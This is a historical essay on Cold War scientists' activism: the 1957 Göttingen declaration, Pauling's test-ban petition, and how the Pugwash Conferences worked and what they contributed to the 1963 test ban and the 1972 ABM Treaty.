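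Hahn gathered most of the names within the week. On 9 April he wrote to Fritz Strassmann, his co-discoverer of fission, that he, Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Gerlach and Max Born would probably give the text to the press in a few days. Strassmann had until Friday to decide whether to add his name. An organiser who can name five such signatories removes much of the risk for everyone he asks afterwards, because none of them has to go first. This is simpler than the conditional signature, but it requires a few people who are willing to go ahead without knowing how many will follow.

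Strassmann replied the next day that he could "of course" sign the promise not to work on weapons, but he objected to a sentence Weizsäcker had included professing the signatories' commitment to the freedom that the West defended against communism. Strassmann thought it showed no willingness to negotiate. He argued that if scientists did not feel entitled to make political proposals, they should remove all the political language. He signed even though the sentence stayed. The sentence gave the eighteen signatories some protection from the charge that had frightened Hahn away from Russell's manifesto.

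The declaration had a factual part, a recommendation and a pledge. The scientists first contradicted Adenauer by stating that each tactical bomb or shell had an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's and was "small" only in comparison with a hydrogen bomb. They then advised a small country like West Germany to expressly and voluntarily give up nuclear weapons of every kind. Finally, they pledged that none of them would take part in any way in making, testing or using such weapons, though they wanted to go on working on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The argument itself probably persuaded some readers, because the head of the government had just given the newspapers a misleading description of a weapon and specialists were correcting it a week later.

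The text went to the press on the morning of Friday 12 April and appeared in Saturday's papers. Kant thinks Hahn chose the day so that people could absorb the text over the weekend before the government had an answer. Strauss telephoned on Friday afternoon, furious. On 17 April Adenauer, Strauss, two generals and several officials met five of the signatories in Bonn. The scientists kept to their position, and the joint communiqué stated that West Germany would still not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask its scientists to help.

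That evening Adenauer described the affair to the federal president, Theodor Heuss, as "the revolt of the atomic scientists". He wrote that it had been very unpleasant at home and abroad, and had taken him completely by surprise, because Strauss had spoken to Hahn and reported that the gentlemen would do nothing. His account is unusually direct evidence of what publication added. Strauss, the defence minister, had known the physicists' opinion for five months but had misjudged whether they would express it in public. The government invited them to Bonn only five days after they did. The comparison is imperfect, since the April text also included the pledge and an explanation of the physics.

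The pledge appeared to require little sacrifice, since nobody was asking the signatories to build a bomb. Adenauer wanted his army to have American warheads, which required no German physicists, so the signatories' refusal could not have delayed his plan. But many of them depended on the government for their research, and ten of the eighteen belonged to the twelve-member group that advised it on nuclear physics. The other two members, Wolfgang Gentner and Willibald Jentschke, had signed the private letter to Strauss but were not among the eighteen. Heisenberg, who chaired the group, stayed away from the meeting in Bonn, citing ill health, which Hahn suspected was only half the truth. Heisenberg was agitated by a press report that he was a Social Democrat with ambitions to become a minister. Hahn's diary also records that he talked Heisenberg out of a clumsy statement that he had signed the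 declaration but had nothing to do with it.

Because of the pledge, any later government that wanted a German bomb would know that most of its senior nuclear physicists would have to break a public promise to help. Any younger physicist it tried to recruit would know this too. They could not have learned this from an appeal for disarmament.

### The eighteen after 1957

The group soon found it hard to act together. Most signatories wanted to keep quiet until the federal election of September 1957, because the Social Democrats were campaigning against nuclear arms and a second intervention would look partisan. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority. In November Hahn spoke to about 2,000 people in Vienna, where opponents at the door handed out leaflets accusing him of betraying the secret of the atom bomb to the Allies. Meanwhile the declaration had helped start a mass campaign against nuclear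 arms that was further to the left than most scientists in the group liked.

On 25 March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons within NATO, which meant aircraft and missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. In May Weizsäcker published a series of articles, "Living with the Bomb", about the prospects for limiting the danger of nuclear war. Most of the eighteen thought he was abandoning their position. Max von Laue wanted to stop him speaking for the group, but Hahn would not agree. In July Born wrote that their cause looked lost, though he wanted to try once more.

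Born, Laue and Hahn discussed issuing a statement of their own. Hahn decided against it because people would say that three ossified old scholars could not come to terms with modern developments while the younger men evidently had. Eighteen physicists had been willing to sign in 1957, so a statement with three names in 1958 would have drawn attention to the fifteen who were missing. Any group faces this difficulty after a successful joint statement. Some of the eighteen had already dropped out for practical reasons. Karl Wirtz, for example, felt that his work in the German nuclear programme required him to be neutral. Kant suspects that some of the signatories had been frightened by their own courage.

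The quarrel was about what to say next, and the signatories did not have to agree on that to keep the pledge. Each of the eighteen could go on refusing weapons work by himself, whatever he thought of Weizsäcker's articles. A pledge has this advantage over an appeal, which needs the group to keep pressing governments if they ignore it the first time.

The declaration failed as an appeal, because the government and parliament went ahead with nuclear arming. West Germany never had its own bomb, but there are several reasons for this that do not involve the eighteen. Adenauer's promise of 1954 was part of the treaties that admitted the country to NATO. The United States kept custody of the warheads intended for German forces and offered its own nuclear protection in place of a national arsenal. The nearest thing to a German programme was Strauss's secret plan in 1957 and 1958 to develop nuclear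 weapons jointly with France and Italy, which de Gaulle ended soon after he came to power. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

The pledge might have obstructed Strauss's plan if the plan had reached the point of needing physicists, but de Gaulle cancelled it before then. At most, the declaration made a German bomb harder to staff and harder to defend in public, at a time when other obstacles were already enough to prevent one.

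### Pauling's petition: one demand

The Göttingen signatories had deliberately raised no objection to nuclear tests, but ending them was Pauling's only demand. He wrote his petition in May 1957, after a speech at Washington University in St Louis, with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. The signatories urged governments to make an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs at once. They argued that every test spread more radioactive material over the world and so harmed more people, including children born with serious defects. They also warned that an agreement would become harder to reach as more countries acquired the bomb, which only three then had.

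About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks, and Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, then sent the petition abroad. The petition had 9,235 signatures from more than forty countries when it went to the United Nations on 13 January 1958, and later additions brought the total to 11,021. Kant notes that Born, Hahn and Heisenberg signed. The total claimed for the Stockholm Appeal was about 45,000 times as large, but Pauling's signatories were named scientists on a list that others could check.

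The signatories included more than two hundred members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so the list nominally had the balance between the blocs that Russell had wanted and failed to get. But signing was riskier for the Americans, who were opposing their government's policy on a military question, often while their laboratories depended on government money. The Soviet academicians were supporting official policy, since their government was itself calling for an end to tests. The American signatures were therefore better evidence of independent conviction. The Soviet signatures showed at least that the Soviet government was willing to let its leading scientists sign a Western chemist's petition, which their absence from Russell's list had left in doubt.

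At a press conference on 5 June 1957, when only the American names were public, President Eisenhower said that many scientists seemed to be outside their own field of competence, and that the protest "looks almost like an organized affair". Both points weaken the petition as testimony about fallout. Few of the signatories had studied radiation injury, and those who relied on the same few estimates added little to them. But the petition also served to show how many scientists would publicly support a test ban. For that purpose it hardly matters that someone had organised it, since gathering 2,000 signatures always takes organisation.

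Government scientists disputed the size of the harm more than its existence. They thought the risk from tests was small compared with other risks that people accepted, and worth taking to get better weapons. A reader could agree with Pauling about the biology and still side with them. The narrow demand was practical because governments could comply with it without first settling every other dispute about disarmament, and their rivals could detect most violations from a distance. It is harder to say how much the petition contributed to the test ban negotiations, since the powers had been exchanging proposals before Pauling wrote it.

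The signatories' names were not secret, but in June 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. Pauling refused to identify his helpers because he believed they would suffer reprisals, and he refused again that October. The senators could have sought his prosecution for contempt of Congress, but they did not.

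## How the Pugwash Conferences began and worked

Pugwash was an early example of a Track II dialogue, in which well-connected people from rival states discuss policy without representing their governments. Diplomats sometimes call official talks between governments Track I. Participants in a Track II dialogue cannot sign a treaty, but they can try out ideas that an ambassador could not mention without seeming to commit his country, and tell officials at home how the other side responded. Pugwash's founders had intended to hold only the one conference that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto called for, which took them two years to arrange.

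### Eaton's offer

On 13 July 1955, four days after Russell presented the manifesto, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton wrote from Ohio, offering to pay for the conference anonymously if the scientists held it in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Eaton had made $100 million in utilities, cars and steel, lost most of it in the Depression, and recovered through a risky investment in an iron mine beneath an Ontario lake, as Nickerson recounts in *Taking a Stand* (2013). He had recently decided to turn his family's house in Pugwash into a retreat for scholars. Rotblat recalled that some organisers took the letter for a hoax, because in England Captain Pugwash was a comic pirate in children's books and a television cartoon.

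They also had a better offer from Nehru, and had already sent invitations to a meeting in New Delhi when Russell cancelled it. In Rotblat's account, he remembered Eaton's letter only after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising had died down. But Nickerson, citing a letter from Rotblat to Russell, dates the decision to approach Eaton to September 1956, before the uprising began, so the Indian plan may have been in trouble earlier than Rotblat remembered. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had also offered money, for a meeting in Monaco or aboard his yacht, but Russell did not want to be involved. The organisers accepted Eaton's money and told him they would control the proceedings and publicity.

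### Invitations and refusals

When Russell invited Niels Bohr in August 1956, he said an unofficial meeting was needed because United Nations committees worked too slowly and the scientists on them, as official delegates, were limited in what they could say. He hoped that scientists who "represent nobody" might also reach a larger public.

The organisers sent 64 invitations to the Pugwash meeting, 30 scientists accepted and 22 came. On 29 April 1957, Rotblat told Russell that the "very poor response" worried him more than money did. The organisers were still inviting Americans in early July, just before the conference opened. Many of those who refused had other engagements, according to a later summary by Rotblat that Nickerson quotes. Some feared that the conference had ulterior motives or a political bias, and a small minority thought that scientists should not meddle in such matters. These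 attitudes lasted until after the sixth conference, in Moscow in 1960.

Nickerson did not use the letters declining the conference itself, which Rotblat and Cecil Powell handled. She studied the letters of scientists who had refused to sign the manifesto two years earlier. Several of their reasons had nothing to do with the company they would be keeping:

- Bohr wrote that the perils were "now common knowledge" and asked what new information a declaration could contain. He also worried that it might get in the way of a United Nations conference that summer, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion.
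- Lord Adrian and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha were both involved in studies of the effects of nuclear explosions. Adrian wanted to remain an impartial adviser, and Bhabha did not want to commit himself before his group had reached its conclusions.
- Wolfgang Pauli doubted that physicists could agree on a resolution, or that scientists by themselves had enough moral force to move governments.
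- The cancer researcher Alexander Haddow preferred a permanent science council within the United Nations.

Bohr's first objection hardly applies to a private conference, because participants can learn from one another even when the public already knows the danger. A closed meeting would also have met some of Adrian's concern, since he could have attended without signing a political demand. But these letters may not give the whole explanation, since Adrian and Pauli both signed the Mainau Declaration, which was just as public as Russell's manifesto. After the launch, Haddow wrote to Russell that he was now "perplexed whether I may have failed in my duty".

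### Twenty-two people in a schoolhouse

The conference opened on 7 July 1957 in a Masonic hall that normally served as a one-room schoolhouse. The hosts took out the desks, built a makeshift table and borrowed chairs from the villagers. Eaton's house was too small for everyone, so some scientists slept in railway carriages that his company had sent. Russell, at 85, was not well enough to travel, so he sent a tape recording in which he named Powell and Rotblat as his deputies.

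Seven of the 22 participants came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Five lived under communist governments, compared with one of the manifesto's eleven signatories. The group included fourteen physicists, two biophysicists, a psychiatrist and a lawyer. Eric Burhop, who had helped to prepare the conference, also came to Pugwash, but the organisers listed him as staff because Russell feared that Burhop's far-left reputation would harm the conference.

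Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. The first item on the agenda was the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, on which even Western scientists were divided. The Soviet and Western participants at first seemed to disagree about how dangerous radiation was, but they soon found that they differed only in their approach to the question, and they quickly agreed on a report. On the second item, the control of nuclear weapons, they managed only to draw up a programme for later discussion. On the third, the responsibility of scientists, they agreed on eleven common beliefs. One, which even the participants from Moscow and Beijing accepted, was that science develops best when it is "free from interference by any doctrine imposed from the outside".

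Twenty of the 22 participants endorsed the closing statement. Leo Szilard, who had organised the 1945 petition against using the bomb, made a habit of not signing public statements, and the Canadian John Foster abstained largely for personal reasons. The statement therefore had the support from Soviet and Chinese scientists, including Dmitri Skobeltsyn, that Russell had failed to get in 1955. The meeting was closed to reporters, and participants could hear what the others thought before deciding whether to back the statement.

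### Why physicists could trust each other

Rotblat attributed the success of the first conference mainly to the participants being scientists, who knew one another personally or through their papers and had faith in one another's scientific integrity. This is a reasonable basis for trust on technical questions. A physicist's reputation depends on results that others can check, and giving false figures to people able to recognise them would damage it. Such checking had already worked between the blocs in 1955, when Emanuel tested Rotblat's theory of the Bikini bomb against Soviet data.

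But a scientist can be honest about fallout and still not know, or not be free to say, what his government intends. Rotblat also claimed that scientists' training helped them to discuss politics objectively. Kraft and Sachse (2020) are more sceptical. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, they describe the idea that scientists could set aside their national allegiances as a myth. National posturing was constant at the meetings, but they think the project needed the myth because it gave participants a reason to come, and to keep coming, when relations between their governments were bad. They also point out that many of the founders, besides sharing a background in physics, were about the same age, had made their careers in the 1930s and moved in the same cosmopolitan circles. It probably also helped that few of the invited scientists accepted, since those who expected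 a propaganda exercise had mostly stayed at home.

Rotblat wrote in 1998 that no participant had ever walked out of a meeting. He was not a neutral witness, but a walkout would have been hard to hide.

### The working rules

Pugwash had no written constitution and no formal members. Anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite", though this did not guarantee another invitation. The first conference set up a Continuing Committee to arrange more meetings, consisting of Russell, Powell, Rotblat, Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In December 1957 it had to decide what kind of meetings to hold. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had outlined three:

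| Type | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Discuss general problems and issue resolutions to the world |
| B | Smaller | Clarify scientists' own thinking and study the social effects of science |
| C | Smallest | Discuss immediate political problems, mainly to influence governments |

Russell wanted type A and Szilard argued fiercely for type C. In his 1998 memoir, Rotblat says the committee took the only vote in its history and made type C its main activity by a small majority. In 2001 he wrote that, after two days of heated debate, it agreed to pursue both B and C. Russell had written the public appeal and chaired the committee, but in both accounts he lost, and the committee decided to work mostly in private.

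The procedure that developed went roughly as follows:

1. The Continuing Committee chose the subject and the participants, often on the recommendation of earlier ones.
2. Participants came in a personal capacity. None of them spoke officially for a government or an institution.
3. They usually read one another's papers in advance, though at the first conference they had largely improvised.
4. They talked without reporters present. Outside the room they could use what they had heard, but could not say who had said it.
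5. After an annual conference, the committee published a statement of the main findings and recommendations. The small workshops, of 25 to 30 people around a table, did not have to agree on anything.
6. Participants took the ideas home and passed them on to any officials they knew.

Rotblat said the privacy was meant to encourage frankness, not to keep secrets. Original ideas often sound half-baked at first, and people would have kept them to themselves if the press had been there. The organisers also left time for picnics, concerts and walks, and set aside small rooms where two or three people could talk alone.

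The committee grew to nine in 1958, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1962 those countries had two members each, and Eastern Europe, Western Europe and Asia had one each. The committee thus had a political balance that Russell had never achieved among his signatories, although only a third of its members came from communist countries. There were ten national groups by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. They followed nuclear developments at home, reported to the committee and paid it an annual contribution.

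The conferences soon became too big for the kind of conversation possible in the schoolhouse. The 1962 London conference had 175 participants. The organisers introduced working groups in 1961 and study groups in 1964. Some scientists wanted a smaller forum for the two superpowers alone, so the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group grew out of Pugwash. Its participants could concentrate on a dispute between Washington and Moscow without having to interest everybody else. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers, including during the Vietnam War, but also finds that the conferences had limits as a forum.

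### Individuals in name

The rule that everyone came as an individual meant different things in the two blocs. In 1955 Hermann Muller had warned Russell that participants from communist countries "must be regarded as delegates", and he was largely right. Kraft and Sachse report that communist governments chose politically reliable scientists, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Rotblat stressed that the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent its best people, such as the physicists Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, and that they spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. Both accounts can be true, since a government could select and brief its scientists without controlling everything they said.

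This lack of independence was useful because a Soviet academician with direct links to the Kremlin could report what he had heard to people who made decisions, and what he said gave his listeners some idea of what his government would tolerate. Western participants could criticise their governments openly but often had nobody in office to report to. That changed after the Moscow conference of 1960, when the American and British governments began to take the meetings seriously. The meetings became a more useful channel between governments but less independent of them. Later participants included Henry Kissinger, Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British government.

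### Attempts to steer the meetings

On the drive to the first conference in Pugwash, Rotblat shared a car with Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, whom the others knew as Topchiev's interpreter. Within half an hour, Rotblat had concluded that Pavlichenko also had another assignment. At the opening session, Topchiev made a statement in Russian and Pavlichenko added party propaganda to the translation. Rabinowitch told him that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and gave the correct version, and Pavlichenko was more careful after that.

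In 1960 Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates to a Soviet disarmament congress in Moscow. Several members were willing, since Pugwash also wanted disarmament. Rotblat objected that taking part in an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. In Kuran's terms, Topchiev's public preference was the opposite of his private one. He had made the request out of duty to Moscow, but he still wanted to protect Pugwash as a channel between the two sides and could say so only in private.

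Many people in the West believed that the KGB was manipulating the conferences. In 1961 the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Pauling published a study claiming that communists had exploited them. The Western organisers tried to prevent such charges by inviting people from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to the establishment, and by using the word "peace" carefully, because Western audiences associated it with Soviet propaganda.

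Once the British government had decided that Pugwash was genuine, it too tried to use the conferences, seeking the sort of influence over British participants that Moscow already had over Soviet ones. Officials gave Rotblat unsolicited advice about whom to invite, what to discuss and what line to take. He later found a letter in which a senior Foreign Office official complained of how hard it was "to get Prof Rotblat to pay any attention to what we think". The official wanted a new organiser for the British delegation but was not hopeful of getting one.

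### Parting from Eaton

Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He kept out of the discussions at first, but at the fifth conference, in 1959, he insisted on changes to the public statement. He was also campaigning for better relations with the Soviet Union and for American recognition of China. He had become friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the Soviet Union awarded Eaton the Lenin Peace Prize.

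The American members of the committee worried that newspapers might mistake Eaton's opinions for those of Pugwash, which American foundations were already wary of. These members published a statement thanking him for his generosity and regretting that he would not keep it separate from his politics. The committee stopped asking him for money. The Americans even wanted to drop the name Pugwash, and proposed "P-COSWA", with a silent P, as a compromise, but the other members refused.

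According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018), the Austrian Theodor Körner Foundation had already largely funded the third and fourth conferences, and in the 1960s the host country's national science academy usually paid. This freed Pugwash from a donor with strong opinions, though the academies in communist countries were close to the state. But the conferences met in a different place each year, so no single government could control them through money.

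### Closed meetings and public statements

A scientist at a Pugwash meeting could see which of his foreign colleagues would discuss inspection seriously, and they could see that he knew. This common knowledge was limited to the people in the room. A physicist in Manchester who was waiting for others to speak out could count the names on the manifesto, but he learned nothing from a private meeting. Privacy also let participants propose something and drop it the next day without embarrassment, but it meant that a government that heard of the proposal second-hand could not hold anyone to it. The secrecy has also made Pugwash's influence on arms control treaties hard to trace, because its leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone, and the committee's minutes are often little more than a list of items.

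Pugwash still made some public statements. After the third conference, in September 1958, nearly 10,000 people came to a hall in Vienna to hear Russell and nine other speakers. There Pugwash issued the Vienna Declaration, a six-page account of its principles, which thousands of scientists later endorsed. But its leaders left mass campaigning to others. When British activists founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in January 1958, Russell became its president and Rotblat joined its executive committee. The two men soon agreed that it was wasteful for both of them to be active in both organisations, and that the organisations might sometimes pursue their aims in different ways. Rotblat resigned from the Campaign's committee after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash, while Russell gave more and more of his time to protest.

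The last Pugwash conference Russell attended was in London in 1962. The participants were by then a respectable gathering, and he expected them to hiss him. All of them gave him a standing ovation except Lord Hailsham, who attended as the government's minister for science.

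## What Pugwash contributed to arms control treaties

The London conference of September 1962 also produced a technical proposal, which Khrushchev and Kennedy were arguing about in their letters by December. The test ban treaty that their governments signed the next summer did not use it.

Pugwash's contribution to each treaty is therefore its counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the conferences. If meetings between a government's scientists and their foreign colleagues raised the probability that it would accept a treaty from 0.6 to 0.8, they had real influence, even though the government would probably have accepted the treaty without them. Nobody can measure these probabilities for the 1960s, so historians can only ask whether an idea reached the people who decided, whether it was new to them, and whether they had other sufficient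 reasons for acting as they did.

### Black boxes and the test ban of 1963

By 1962 the American, British and Soviet governments had spent four years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to check that nobody was testing underground. A test in the atmosphere releases debris that other countries can collect, but according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, seismic waves are the only initial sign of an underground explosion. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves. The first movement a seismometer records is a good clue to the cause, because an explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction while an earthquake pulls it inwards in some, but background noise can mask that movement from thousands of kilometres away. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that they would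 spy.

Three American and three Soviet scientists at the London conference proposed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". The Soviet Union would allow sealed, unmanned instruments in its earthquake zones, close enough to record the first movement clearly. Representatives of an international commission, or of the other side, would visit from time to time to collect the records, but no foreigner would have to live at a station.

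Officials were interested but doubtful. In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but would not remove the need for verification. The Press' *A-Test Ban* (1962) reports that he also thought a useful system would need very many boxes and that somebody might interfere with the instruments. Solly Zuckerman, who had been an observer at a Pugwash meeting in Cambridge that August, expected two or three stations to offer "endless possibilities for argument" about their size, equipment and location. Dean, the American negotiator who reported this, added in *Letter from Dean to Rusk and Foster, December 28* that while the experts argued, the Soviet Union would in effect be demanding a halt to tests without any inspection.

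Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter of 19 December, offering three stations, and described it as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, and that none of them was a seismologist. The Pugwash rule that participants represented nobody had made it easy for the scientists to sign the proposal and for Kennedy to disown it.

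He did have the proposal studied. His advisers found that the three Soviet sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so the instruments would help to detect tremors but not to tell earthquakes from explosions. Kennedy wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three. The two sides' positions that winter were:

| | Soviet offer | American request |
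|---|---|---|
| Unmanned stations in the Soviet Union | 3 | At least 7 to 10 |
| On-site inspections a year | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10, later 7 (earlier 12 to 20) |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) summarises figures from congressional hearings that show why automatic stations could not replace inspectors. About 170 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union were strong enough to be confused with a test of two or three kilotons. National detection systems could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and would have some evidence about another 75, which left 75 unexplained. Estimates of how much the automatic stations would improve identification ran from 15 to 60 per cent. If the stations had explained that share of the 75, between 30 and 64 tremors a year would have remained. If one of 30 was a secret test, seven inspections chosen at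 random would have had a 23 per cent chance of finding it, and three a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by ruling out tremors in remote places or under deep water, but they would still have to visit sites in person.

The scientists' proposal itself came close to acceptance. According to a later message to Khrushchev, drafted for both Western leaders, the difference over automatic stations "appears to be fairly narrow" (U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). But the Soviet Union still offered three inspections and the West still wanted seven.

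In the summer of 1963 the three governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could watch for violations with its own equipment, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. Britain and the United States had proposed a draft treaty of this kind in August 1962, shortly before the London conference, so the idea of a partial ban did not come from the failure of the boxes. The boxes had almost no influence on the treaty's terms, and at most gave the two leaders something to negotiate about during a difficult winter.

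Pugwash may have helped in less specific ways, for example by introducing future government advisers to their Soviet counterparts. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) surveyed what historians have written about the conferences. According to a summary by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (*History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, 2019), it found the conferences particularly associated with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and cited people closely involved in both negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony deserves some weight, but governments had plenty of other reasons to act in 1963. Documents in the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of the bomb. There were also other unofficial channels. The magazine editor Norman Cousins visited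 Khrushchev twice, in 1962 and 1963, as Kennedy's emissary, and Pietrobon (2016) argues that his visits helped to move the treaty forward.

### Why a defence can be dangerous

The stronger case for Pugwash's contribution concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists argued in the early 1960s that ABMs, although they seem to threaten nobody, could speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis.

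Suppose two countries, A and B, have 1,000 warheads each and no defences. If A strikes first and destroys 80 per cent of B's warheads, B can still fire back with 200, enough to ruin A, so A has good reason not to strike. Now suppose A has 200 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. If B attacked first with all its warheads, 800 would still get through, but if A attacked first, the interceptors could stop B's entire reply. The defence is therefore much more useful to A if A strikes first. In a crisis, this gives A more reason to attack, and B, knowing this, may decide to attack before A does.

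B can restore the balance in calmer times by building more warheads. To get 200 past the interceptors after losing 80 per cent of its force, it needs 400 survivors, and so 2,000 warheads in all. B has then built 1,000 more warheads in response to 200 interceptors, and A may feel obliged to match them.

The Soviet Union started to deploy interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963 and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal, according to von Hippel's *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025).

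The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend only its capital and one missile base, and in 1974 they agreed to defend only one of the two. The treaty was part of SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreements between the two countries, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

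### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case that Pugwash helped to bring about the ABM Treaty in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), for which he worked in the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry. His explanation has four steps:

1. American scientists concluded that missile defences were destabilising.
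2. They persuaded leading Soviet scientists at Pugwash and at the smaller meetings that grew out of it.
3. The Soviet scientists put the argument to their country's leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limit missile defences because of it.

Nobody disputes that American scientists held this view, and they had reached it without Soviet help. Several of the Americans who came to Pugwash had already discussed arms control with strategists at home. Participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar around 1960 included Henry Kissinger, Jerome Wiesner, the biochemist Paul Doty and the economist Thomas Schelling (Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Through the Pugwash talks, the Americans passed on an idea they already had, although enthusiasts for Track II dialogue often say that unofficial talks produce new ideas.

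Most of the Soviet participants were unfamiliar with the idea that each side should preserve the other's ability to retaliate. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Soviet scientists did not accept it at first. Soviet military planners still aimed to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a warning that defences would reward striking first had little force for them.

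Brennan, an American strategist who attended the 1962 meetings, thought that most of the Soviet participants who could read English were not really familiar with Western writing on nuclear strategy (*Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, 1963). In private conversations that he could not have had by post, he described to four of them a lock on nuclear weapons that only a distant headquarters could open, so that a desperate commander could not use the weapons without authorization. General Nikolai Talensky, the former atomic energy chief Vasily Emelyanov and the physicist Igor Tamm showed little interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovich studied Brennan's sketch for less than a minute, remarked that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and took the sketch away with him.

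The best evidence that the Americans changed anyone's mind about missile defence concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led its Pugwash group. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two American scientists who had met him before and after credited the informal meetings in between. Their account is consistent with the dates of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group's first session, which was held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964 and had anti-missile systems on the agenda. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* lists a paper by Millionshchikov, dated the second day, among the session's records.

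This is good evidence, but it comes from the people who believed they had persuaded Millionshchikov, and accounts of his opinions differ. He also had a reason to sound agreeable, since he was responsible for keeping the channel open. His predecessor, Alexander Topchiev, had formally made a request to Pugwash and then privately thanked Rotblat for opposing it. If Millionshchikov did change his mind, less prominent colleagues probably did too.

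The Pugwash meetings probably persuaded some people in the Soviet Union who would otherwise have changed their minds about missile defence later or not at all. Some Soviet opponents of missile defence reached their view by thinking about it for themselves and reading American publications, and not all of them had been to Pugwash, but Evangelista considers them unusually independent. Others would have found it hard to follow the debate in print. In 1962 Pugwash abandoned its plan for an international arms control journal after the Soviet members of the editorial board said that there could be no Russian edition for circulation in their country, at least at first. Americans writing for one another also argued from American interests. In person, they could explain why limits would make the Soviet Union safer too, and try again when the first explanation failed.

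Evangelista has much less evidence of what Soviet scientists told their leaders. Several scientists had access through personal or institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to Alexei Kosygin, the premier, or to the commission that dealt with arms control. But there is almost no record of a scientist making the case to a leader directly, so Evangelista relies on signs that the leadership was following the discussions. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against him, and their disagreement drew the leadership's attention. That December, government officials attended a meeting of the study group in Moscow. Soviet decisions on arms were highly secret, so the lack of records is only weak evidence that scientists made no direct appeals.

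The Soviet government eventually used the American scientists' reasoning in public and in private talks with American officials. It may have believed the argument, or simply found it the easiest way to tell Washington that it was ready to negotiate. Kosygin had rejected the argument in June 1967, when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him at the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. If Soviet scientists had been making the argument since 1964, they had not yet persuaded him, but his rejection also suggests that hearing it from American officials was not enough.

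Kubbig (1998) came to a stronger conclusion in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before. He argues that the Americans in Pugwash and the study group brought about a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position on missile defence, and that the two groups did much to lay the foundations of the 1972 agreements. The agreements might still have been reached in another way if the scientists had never met.

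### Other reasons for the ABM Treaty

Soviet leaders had reasons other than the scientists' argument to limit missile defences. Their own projects had gone badly, and some of their experts had concluded that an effective system was not feasible. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted some kind of arms agreement to improve relations with the United States. American officials repeatedly explained the dangers of missile defence before and during the SALT negotiations. Evangelista also lists the rough equality the two arsenals had reached, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War. Soviet strategy also shifted during the 1960s from striking first towards deterring an attack by being able to retaliate. Scientists may have contributed to this change, but much of the pressure for it came from the military.

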